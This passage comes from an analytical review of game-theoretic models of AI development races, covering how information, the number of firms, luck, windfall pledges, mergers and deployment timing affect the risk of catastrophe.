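again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, safety is half of capability. At µ = 1.5, the strongest possible team chooses 0.75, which is what every team chose when none knew its strength, and all others choose less. The winner's capability averages 1, so the risk is 50%.

Finally, suppose that every team knows all the capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay if es is at most Δ, so the leader chooses

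s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ is greater than e. The second team keeps its score level with the leader's, so the leader cannot add precautions without losing the race. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a lead of 0.5 means none.

The table below gives the risks for two teams at µ = 1.5, averaged over all possible capabilities. The second column shows the loss that corresponds to each level of enmity when the winner's advantage, W, is 1.

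| Enmity e | Loss C | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0% | 18% | 7% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But in this example, the risk under private information never falls below about 15%, no matter how small enmity becomes or how large the loss. The risk remains even if teams care only about avoiding catastrophe, because a weak team that added precautions would let an even weaker and less careful team win.

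Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas support this for the change from no information to either private or public information. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity and on µ. At µ = 1.5, public information is slightly more dangerous when enmity is 1 and slightly safer when it is 0.5. With enmity at 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once µ exceeds about 1.67, and at µ = 3 the risk is 16% with public information and 8% with private information.

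This is because, as capabilities spread out, the danger falls faster under private information than under public information. Under private information, only weak teams take risks, so an unsafe team can win only if all the teams are weak. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the probability of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

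### More teams

Under no information and under public information, adding teams always raises the risk of disaster, unless disaster is already certain or the teams would choose full safety anyway. When no team knows its strength, a cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. With more rivals, the added risk matters less to the team because it is less likely to win. Under public information, the average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), so close races are more common when there are more teams.

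Private information can reverse the effect, as these figures for e = 0.5 show.

| | 2 teams, µ = 1.5 | 5 teams, µ = 1.5 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 33% | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| Public information | 30% | 54% | 10% | 22% |

At µ = 5, a race between two teams is unsafe only if both have a capability below 1.5, which has a probability of 9%. With five teams, the incentive to cut corners extends up to a capability of 3, but all five must fall below that cut-off, which has a probability of 8%. Unsafe winners are also closer to the cut-off on average, and so more careful. The risk falls to its lowest level, 1.25%, with four teams, then rises to 17% with ten.

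Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would be useful only in special cases, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2026 model of a fragmented industry, which Gan cites, competition also shifts resources toward speed.

### When the best score does not guarantee a win

In the original model, the smallest lead in score wins the race for certain. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, identifies this jump as a cause of the race to the bottom. A team that is just behind can win by giving up almost no safety, so it always does, and so does its rival. If luck also plays a part, a small cut buys only a small improvement in the odds. The post shows that a team then gains by cutting safety only if

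(proportional fall in its safety) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)r

where r is the rival's safety divided by its own. For two equally careful teams with an enmity of 0.5, the right side is 0.5. Lowering safety from 90% to 89.1%, a proportional fall of 1%, pays only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2%, for example from 50% to more than 51%. Against a rival that is twice as safe, the right side is zero and cutting safety never pays.

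Even a team with no enmity, which wants only to avoid catastrophe, can have a reason to cut safety if it is well behind a more reckless rival. The post considers a team that can move gradually toward its rival's low level of safety and would have an even chance of winning if it went all the way. As corrected in the comments, the result is that a team with less than a 25% chance of winning should cut safety until it reaches 25%, however reckless the rival is.

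*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the Armstrong model. A state whose score leads by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 73% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to the original, in which the leader always wins.

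The effect is largest for two states that know they are level. In the original model they take no precautions, and catastrophe is certain. With luck, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning from one half by about mε/4, and the condition from the forum post gives an equilibrium at

s = 2/(me)

At e = 0.9, lowering m from 10 to 5 raises safety from 0.22 to 0.44, and both states take every precaution if m is below about 2.2. A worse catastrophe lowers e and, as before, makes both states more careful.

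Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that states are always at least as safe when none knows its own capability as when each knows only its own. In their example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Making a race less decisive raises the risk because the weaker, less careful state wins more often, but also lowers it because states gain less by cutting corners. The second effect is strong under public information, because closely matched rivals, which cut safety the most in a decisive race, now have the least reason to. Under private information, states never learn how close they are in capability, so they adjust more slowly.

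The 2013 paper's warning about openness therefore depends on the model's assumptions and the values chosen. Even without luck, its formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both kinds of information for the values in this example. Adding luck also removes the 15% floor found above, because states choose full safety as enmity approaches zero. In a race where firms can slow down and watch each other, secrecy about capabilities makes it harder to sustain a slower pace, as Gan notes of the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

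Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races:

- **Public information, small gap:** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, put a satellite in orbit four months later.
- **Private information, large gap:** The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in the late 1950s, hoping that the Americans would give up. They built faster instead, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.
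- **Private information, small gap:** South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.
- **Public information, large gap:** Most states that are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have not tried to catch up.

These cases fit the model loosely. The American missile programme shows that a state may speed up when it thinks it is behind, but the Americans were wrong about their position, and in the model no team makes that mistake. The cases also mostly show how fast states built, while the model is about how many precautions teams give up.

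The atomic bomb is a closer match for the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb quickly. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The United States was also at war with Germany by 1942, so greater enmity could explain much of this change.

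### Whose safety counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions matter. They make overall safety a weighted average, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. With no information about capabilities and no luck, the equilibrium for two states becomes

s = µ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e)

In the example with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, giving the loser's safety equal weight raises the risk from 25% to 62.5%. A state that wins now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. The other half comes when its rival wins, and at e = 1 the state doesn't care about that benefit.

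In the build-or-pause game, by contrast, danger from the loser's system made racing less attractive. The results differ because a weighted average divides a fixed amount of danger between two states, whereas independent risks add to each other. If each state's system could independently cause a catastrophe in the Armstrong model, a state would suffer from its own carelessness even after losing, so it would take at least as many precautions as before. At e = 0.8, both states would choose full safety, eliminating the 6% risk that exists when only the winner's system matters. At e = 1, each would still choose a safety level of 0.75, but the total risk would be 44% because either system could fail.

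*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. A catastrophe follows if any player passes a threshold whose position nobody knows in advance, so the risk to everyone depends on the least careful player. If there is no catastrophe, players with looser restrictions are more likely to win the prize. Any player stricter than the laxest one can loosen its restrictions to that level without adding danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level.

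In Polborn's model, complete recklessness by all players is always an equilibrium, however bad the catastrophe. Safer equilibria can also exist, and a larger loss makes them easier to sustain, but whether they hold depends only on the player who values the prize most relative to the loss. If that player would loosen its restrictions further, the others' caution can't prevent it. If winning depends strongly enough on having looser restrictions, the safer equilibria disappear even when every player's prize is tiny compared with its loss.

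Polborn also finds that a race between two players can be more reckless than a race among many. His equilibrium condition implies that two is the worst number when the prize is worth less than the loss from catastrophe. Loosening safety slightly is more likely to decide the contest against one rival than against several. The added danger doesn't shrink in the same way as rivals are added, because it threatens the player whoever wins. In the Armstrong model, teams give less weight to the danger they would create by winning as their chance of winning falls, so adding teams usually increases the risk.

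### Timing, spread and extreme enmity

The teams in the Armstrong model choose once, simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as the end point of a ratchet, in which each team repeatedly gives up a little safety in response to the others. But in a longer race, a team can also wait and learn. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that decide when to deploy a technology they gradually come to understand better. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is not too wide, the one behind takes the risk of deploying an unsafe version, and the danger falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer, the reverse of the 2013 result for public information.

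The formulas for average risk assume, for convenience, that capabilities are uniformly distributed, although the public-information rule s = Δ/e does not need this assumption. If leading teams hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other's work, close races will be more common than independent draws suggest, and the formulas will understate the danger. Halving the range of capabilities in the first example, from 1.5 to 0.75, raises the risk with no information from 25% to 62.5%.

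Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a catastrophe than see its rival succeed. Extending their reasoning to e = 2, with two teams and µ = 1.5, gives a risk of 62.5% with no information, 67% with private information and 52% with public information, so having no information is no longer the safest condition. The risk with public information is the same as at e = 1. The second team already takes no precautions at that level, so greater enmity does not make the leader cut its own precautions further.

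States may also differ in how much they fear a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear it more than autocracies do, just as they take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a cautious state lowers its own safety when it faces a less cautious rival. On average, the prospect of a worse catastrophe makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged, whatever the states know about each other.

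### Promising to share the prize

Teams that cut corners because losing is much worse than winning could agree to narrow the gap. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which AI developers would commit in advance to giving away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the Armstrong model by having the winner donate a share τ of the prize to good causes. Firms have a "donation enmity" d, which is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a catastrophe.

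The clause has two effects. It multiplies every firm's payoff by 1 − τd, which doesn't affect how firms behave in the race, and it reduces enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Enmity falls because the donated part of the prize is worth the same to a firm no matter who wins. The results below are for two firms with public information, µ = 1.5, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk | Expected payoff per firm |
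|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 30% | 0.53 |
| Half | 0.28 | 17% | 0.64 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Firms gain by pledging everything, because they value a smaller prize without the risk more than the full prize with it. They would accept the full pledge if d were below 0.47. At e = 1, where the race is more dangerous, they would accept it up to d = 0.76. In the paper, the same pattern holds when the danger comes from more firms or a smaller µ.

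A worse catastrophe also makes the clause more acceptable. It lowers enmity (e) and donation enmity (d) in the same proportion, so the clause's acceptability depends on how large d can be relative to e before a firm refuses to sign. That limit is 76% of e when e is 1, 94% when e is 0.5, and 112% when e is 0.1. In the last case, a firm would sign even if it disliked the chosen causes slightly more than it disliked a rival's victory.

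Each firm would still prefer that only its rivals signed. The paper's solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor joins. Firms then compare a race in which all have signed with one in which none has, so no firm can benefit from the others' promises while keeping its own profits.

The paper is less convincing when it argues that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the clause after learning who is ahead. A leader that would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause benefits from having one. If d is 0.2, a pledge of 45% is enough to make full safety its best choice and raises its payoff from 0.6 to 0.91. But a leader with a wide margin is safe anyway and gains nothing by giving money away. With µ = 1.5 and e = 0.5, 44% of races have such a leader. At these values, if the firms have already pledged the whole prize, the leader would be better off without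 the clause in 54% of races. The clause must therefore bind a firm that regrets it, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce it.

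## Firms that divide resources between speed and safety

An AI company must divide the same chips, money and researchers between speed and safety. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), spending more resources on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as the Armstrong race with market structure added.

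Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk in markets below the critical size, but raises it in larger markets.

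### Why more firms spend more on speed

A small model with the same trade-off illustrates how these results can arise. Its formulas and numbers are not those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Suppose n firms have equal budgets. The winner's prize is 10, every firm loses 90 if a catastrophe occurs, and only the winner's system can cause one. If the winner spends its whole budget on speed, the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and this falls in proportion to the share it spends on safety instead. AGI takes one year on average if all firms spend everything on speed, and two years if they spend half. Firms discount future payoffs at 10% a year.

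Let p be the probability that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. A firm that moves a little money from safety to speed slightly raises its chance of reaching AGI now. For each unit of extra chance:

1. The firm gains the value of reaching AGI itself, which is 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p.
2. Its own system becomes more dangerous. Because the risk is proportional to the spending on speed, this costs another 100p.
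3. Reaching AGI ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the payoff it expected from letting the race continue.

In equilibrium the gain equals the two costs, so

10 − 200p = U

U has the same sign as a firm's average payoff from AGI, 10(1 − p)/n − 90p. A firm wins the prize only 1/n of the time, but every catastrophe harms it. Adding firms therefore makes the race worth less to each one, so each has less to lose by ending it quickly and puts more of its resources into speed. Because the total pool of resources is fixed, total speed also rises.

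| Firms | Share spent on speed | Average wait for AGI | Risk once AGI arrives | Value of AGI to each firm | Risk if every budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | 2.9% | 7.1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 24% | 4.1 years | 4.9% | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 29% | 3.5 years | 5.8% | −2.0 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 years | 6.5% | −4.0 | 6.9% |

### Racing towards an expected loss

The critical number of firms is the number at which U is zero. When U is zero, the equilibrium condition gives a risk of 5%. At that risk, AGI is worth 9.5/n − 4.5 to each firm, which is zero when n is about 2.1. So firms gain from AGI on average if there are two of them and lose if there are three.

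For a prize W and a loss D, the critical number in this example is 2 + W/D. This number depends on how quickly cutting safety becomes dangerous. If the risk rose with the square of the spending on speed, so that the first cuts added little risk, the critical number would be 3 + 2W/D, or about 3.2.

When the number of firms is above the critical number, each firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but none can bring that about by leaving. With three firms, each has an expected payoff of −1.5 from racing. If one of them put everything into safety and never reached AGI, its payoff would fall to −3.4, because the other two would still expose it to a catastrophe and it would have no chance of the prize. Dziuda similarly explains, in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or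 not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Bueno de Mesquita connects this with AI company leaders who warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on development. He points out that such requests need not be selfless, since a rule for the whole industry relieves each firm of the pressure to match its rivals. In the model, this behaviour is consistent with self-interest. That does not show that the leaders believe AGI has a negative expected value for their firms, because a leader who expected to gain from AGI could behave in the same way.

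Firms in the illustrative model do take more care when a catastrophe would be worse, because each can make its own system safer and benefits from that safety if it wins. With five firms, doubling the loss from 90 to 180 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 6.5% to 3.3%. This only offsets the larger loss, so the expected loss (risk times loss) stays at about 5.9 and AGI is still worth about −4.0 to each firm. The critical number falls slightly, from 2.11 to 2.06.

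### Why extra resources can raise or lower the risk

A richer firm can afford more researchers for both speed and safety, but in the illustrative model, the effect of wealth on safety depends on whether the firm wants the race to continue.

When firms have larger budgets, they all expect AGI sooner. If AGI has a positive expected value for each firm, having it sooner makes the race more valuable, so a firm has more to lose from a hasty win and spends a larger share of its budget on safety. If the expected value is negative, larger budgets bring the expected loss closer. A firm then has more reason to win before a rival does, and it spends a smaller share on safety. The effect changes sign at the critical number of firms, where the expected value is zero.

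Doubling every budget lowers the risk from 2.9% to 2.3% with one firm and raises it from 6.5% to 6.9% with five, as the last column of the table shows. The change is small with two or three firms because the number of firms is then close to the critical number.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) does not give players a fixed budget. Each player buys safety and performance at the same price per unit, and its payoff is its expected prize minus its spending and its expected loss from disaster. A player can therefore add safety without giving up performance, provided the safety is worth its price. The model measures safety as the odds that a player avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. In one version of the model the risks are independent, and in another only the winner can cause a disaster.

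### How the most reckless player sets the level

Polborn had already studied competition and recklessness alone, in the 2025 model where a catastrophe occurs if any player loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold. In that model, one careful player may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Let x be how loose a player's restrictions are and F(x) the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. The loosest choice, x_max, sets the risk for everyone. Polborn gives every player −1 after a catastrophe. Otherwise the winner i gets a prize of π_i and the others get 0, so π_i measures the prize as a fraction of the loss. A player's expected payoff is

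[1 − F(x_max)] × (its chance of winning) × π_i − F(x_max)

Player i's chance of winning is x_i^α divided by the sum of x_j^α over all players j, where x_i is how loose player i is. The larger α is, the more winning depends on being loose. At α = 3, a player twice as loose as its only rival has 8-to-1 odds of winning.

A stricter player can match the laxest one without changing x_max, so all players choose the same level in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one where players don't randomise).

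To see which levels can last, take two players at the same level, each with an even chance of winning, and let one of them loosen its restrictions by 1%:

1. Its chance of winning rises by α/4 percentage points, which is worth απ/4 points of payoff if there is no catastrophe.
2. The probability of survival falls by ε percent. Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. The player loses 1 + π/2 in a catastrophe, made up of the harm itself and its half-share of the prize.
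3. Loosening doesn't pay if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

ε ≥ απ/(4 + 2π)

The right side increases with π. If the condition holds for the player with the larger π, it holds for the other too, so only the more reckless player's preferences matter.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk P is proportional to looseness, which makes ε equal to P/(1 − P). The lowest risk that can last between two players is then

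P = απ/(4 + (2 + α)π)

where π belongs to the more reckless one. The table uses α = 3. Each player's safety weight here is the loss divided by the prize, or 1/π.

| First player's safety weight | Second player's safety weight | Lowest risk that can last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.7% |

Increasing the weight the first player puts on catastrophe a hundredfold has no effect while the second player's weight stays at 10, but doubling the second player's weight nearly halves the risk.

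Suppose the players, with weights of 100 and 10, start at a risk of 0.7%, the level that two cautious players could sustain. The reckless player does best to loosen its restrictions until the risk is about 1.8%, which gives it a 93% chance of winning. Because the danger has now risen whatever the cautious player does, the cautious player loosens its restrictions to the same level and regains its even chance. The reckless player then raises the risk to about 3.2%, and the cautious player follows again. The process ends at 6.7%, where the reckless player no longer gains by going further.

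This 6.7% is the best case, since every higher level is also an equilibrium. Polborn cites an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in games of this type would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Even in that equilibrium, at α = 30, two players who consider the catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good would accept a risk of at least 42%.

Polborn uses the atomic bomb as his historical example. When Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first heard that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, which in Polborn's terms is a π of zero. By a later account, Compton was willing to proceed if the probability of ignition was no more than about three in a million. This implies a π of about 0.000003 if the bomb was certain to bring victory. Albert Speer, the German armaments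 minister, wrote that Hitler was also uneasy about a chain reaction that might not stop. Even two very cautious sides could have acted recklessly if they disagreed about the probability of ignition, and Polborn doubts that anyone could have known that probability so precisely.

The result weakens if loosening restrictions costs money, as it would if x stood for investment in the technology. A player who values the prize much less than its rivals may then stay below their level rather than pay to catch up. The most eager player still determines how far the others' common level can rise.

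### Mergers

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, consolidation moves resources back towards safety. In their example, merging five firms into two with the same combined resources lowers the risk from 6.5% to 4.9% and delays AGI by about a year.

In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, a merger raises the risk unless it leaves only one developer. With α = 3 and a safety weight of 10 for every player, the lowest sustainable risk is 2.6% with ten players, 4.5% with five and 6.7% with two. A single developer takes no risk because it has no competitors.

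The disagreement comes from how adding rivals changes what a player gains by being slightly more reckless. In Polborn's model, all players end up with a product and then compete for the prize, and this gain shrinks as rivals are added. In the illustrative race, spending more on speed brings a firm's arrival forward by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the firm has less to gain from letting the race continue as rivals join. A merger is therefore more likely to help if the prize goes to whoever arrives first. Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

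Mergers also have drawbacks that are not included in these calculations. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention to slow AI fear it would mainly protect the profits of established firms. A policy that deliberately reduced the number of firms would be open to the same criticism.

### Limits on resources

A cap on computing power or other inputs delays AGI in any market, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives only if there are more firms than the critical number. If there are fewer, the cap makes firms less careful. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. In the illustration, replacing five firms with one lowers the risk from 6.5% to 2.9%, and doubling that firm's budget lowers it further to 2.3%.

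The order matters, because the same support given to five firms would raise the risk. A government would also need to know whether its industry is above or below the critical number, and that depends on how the firms themselves value the prize and the catastrophe.

### Commitments

According to UChicago Harris, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the example race, this happens because a safer rival makes the race more valuable to the other firms, so they have more to lose by hurrying.

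In Polborn's model, much depends on whether the commitment is binding. The players in the earlier example have safety weights of 100 and 10. If the cautious one can permanently fix its restrictions at the 0.7% level before the other chooses, the reckless one stops at about 1.8%, because it already wins 93% of the time and has little more to gain.

| | Both choose freely | Cautious player commits first |
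|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Cautious player's payoff | −0.062 | −0.017 |
| Reckless player's payoff | −0.020 | 0.074 |

Both players gain, although the cautious one almost gives up the prize. But once the reckless player has chosen 1.8%, the cautious player would like to loosen its restrictions to match. If it could, the reckless player would have no reason to stop at 1.8%. A promise that the cautious player can revise would therefore bring back the 6.7% equilibrium.

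Polborn writes in a footnote that if players moved in turn, only the safest of the simultaneous-move equilibria would remain. In this example, a first mover that can commit to its choice does better than it would in that equilibrium. One player's safety weight can therefore matter a great deal when that player can commit, even though it has no effect when both choose at once.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model make their decisions once and cannot revise them. The model therefore does not show whether firms that watch each other and adjust could slow down without a binding commitment.

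### A cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, offers a safer route to AGI, and encourages private firms to be more careful.

Adding such a project to the illustration shows when private firms would respond this way. Suppose the project has its own resources, would take ten years on average to reach AGI alone, and never causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that private firms gain nothing if it succeeds. Five private firms then become more careful, because they had expected the race to leave them worse off and the project gives it a chance of ending harmlessly. The risk of catastrophe if one of them wins falls from 6.5% to 6.1%. The overall risk falls to 4.6%, since the project sometimes wins.

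A single private firm does the opposite, raising its spending on speed from 14% to 17% of its budget, because it had expected to gain from AGI and the public project might now win instead. The risk if the firm wins rises from 2.9% to 3.5%. The overall risk still falls, to 2.2%, but only because the public project wins more than a third of the time.

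## Deploying before a rival does

A developer with a working but poorly tested system can deploy it now or spend longer making it safe, at the risk that a rival deploys first. *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025, revised May 2026) models this choice for two states racing to build AGI. Tan starts from real options theory, the branch of finance that deals with investments that can be postponed. Under this theory, waiting is normally better when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic.

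### The two thresholds

In this section, V is the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D each state's loss from a catastrophe, and π the probability that the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developer intends. An unaligned system causes a catastrophe. The first state to deploy is the leader and ends the race. If its system is aligned, the other state, the follower, receives a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

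- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following, as it did against a rival who builds in the build-or-pause game. Leading is better when V is above what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π)

The leader's own payoff is positive only when V is above the survival threshold:

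V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

The "suicide region" lies between the two, where a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more by following. The table uses I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8. Its last column gives the value at which deployment benefits the two states combined. This value is higher because the catastrophe would hit both.

| Loss D | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Joint break-even |
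|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

At V = 2 and D = 10, leading yields −1.4 and following yields −2. Raising D to 100 lowers both payoffs by 18, so leading is still better by 0.6. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe can't deter deployment, and that a larger one only widens the range of values at which states deploy at a loss.

The region exists whenever V_P is below V_S. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, works this out as

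D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. With the values above, D must exceed 1.7 if the follower's share is 20%, and 10 if it is 40%. Tan prints a different condition:

D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π)

This condition contains V, so it can't determine whether a range of V exists. When S is zero, it is the condition for a particular V to lie below the survival threshold. At V = 5 and D = 10 it fails, because 5 is above 3.75, but the region from 1.25 to 3.75 still exists.

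### What if both states wait?

Tan compares leading with following, so one of the two states always deploys. If neither does, there is no prize, cost or catastrophe, and both get zero. Adding that outcome, and giving each state an even chance of being first if both try to deploy, produces a different game at each level of V. For D = 10:

| Value V | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Harmony game |
| 1.25 to 3.75 | Stag hunt |
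| 3.75 to 6.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 6.25 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is where the game is a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that when risk is high relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. A larger D also seems less bleak, because it can make mutual waiting an equilibrium. At V = 5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when D is 10 and in a stag hunt when D is 100.

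Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons depends on the same omission. He finds that the threshold for a nuclear first strike rises with D, and his formula for it is the survival threshold with S = 0. His AGI formula differs because he assumes that a state survives if it refrains from a nuclear strike, but that its rival deploys AGI if it refrains from doing so. If he allowed for a rival that also waits in both cases, D would affect both thresholds.

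How much D counts depends on how likely the rival is to deploy. Suppose a state believes that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability p. With S = 0, it should then deploy only if V is above

(I + (1 − p)(1 − π)D)/π

| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold at D = 10 | Threshold at D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

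The loss, D, matters unless the state is certain that its rival will deploy. If there is a 10% chance that the rival holds back, raising D from 10 to 100 multiplies the threshold by 2.5. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements can work, because they don't change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, though, an agreement can work by lowering p, the probability that the rival deploys.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan puts more weight on the fear of defeat. Tan says states will race because they consider guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The payoffs above don't include such a loss. If the leader's system is aligned, a follower with S = 0 gets nothing, the same as if both had waited. Adding a loss K from defeat lowers the preemption threshold to I/π − K, or from 1.25 to 0.25 if K is 1, so a state becomes more willing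 to deploy when its rival is about to. The survival threshold doesn't change, because a state whose rival is waiting faces no risk of defeat.

### Undercutting and learning

The threat of preemption is a better argument for Tan's lower threshold. V changes over time and may well rise. If each state expects the other to deploy when V reaches 3.75, it gains by deploying at 3.7, and its rival then gains by deploying at 3.65. The undercutting stops only at 1.25, where leading is no better than following. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that this threat equalises the payoffs of two rivals. It also shows that if the gain from moving first is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both adopt late.

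Waiting has a further benefit in Tan's setting, because it gives safety research more time. He sets

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. Doubling the time that gave π = 0.8 raises π to 0.96. At D = 10, the suicide region then shrinks from 1.25–3.75 to 1.04–1.46, and a system worth 2 is worth deploying. But Tan derives and plots his thresholds at a fixed π. Neither formula contains the volatility of V either, although volatility is what makes waiting valuable in the theory he starts from. Kapelko, who builds on the model, acknowledges that the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and ignore the value of waiting while safety improves.

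A small extension shows what learning can do. Suppose that the states can deploy only once a year and that V stays at 2. At D = 10, a state that deploys today while its rival waits gets −1.4. If both wait a year, π rises to 0.95, and both then try to deploy, each expects −0.05. Waiting is therefore the best reply to waiting, even though both know that the race will resume. If π rises by Δ between one opportunity and the next, waiting is better when

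Δ(V/2 + D) > (πV − I)/2

The right side is half the gain from leading instead of following. At D = 10, π has to rise by 2.7 percentage points to make waiting worthwhile. At D = 100, a rise of 0.3 points is enough. A larger loss now favours restraint, because the same amount of learning prevents more expected harm. If the states could deploy at any moment, they would learn almost nothing between opportunities and would undercut each other again. Tan's result therefore fits best when deployment takes no preparation and neither state can tell that the other is about to act.

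### Believing that one's own system is safer

Tan also considers a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. With S = 0, its preemption threshold is

(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self

Suppose a state believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. The threshold is 1.25 when D is zero, 0.625 when D is 10, and zero when D is 20. If D is greater than 20, the state would deploy a system with no economic value just to keep its rival from deploying. Tan calls D(π_self − π_rival) the "saviour premium". As an example of this attitude, he cites Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to competitors whose systems he considered misaligned.

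If each of two states believes that it is the safer one, at least one is wrong. Suppose both systems really have an 80% chance of being aligned, D is 10, and one state deploys at V = 0.625 because it mistakenly believes its own system is safer. Its true expected payoff is −2.5, while following would have given it −2.

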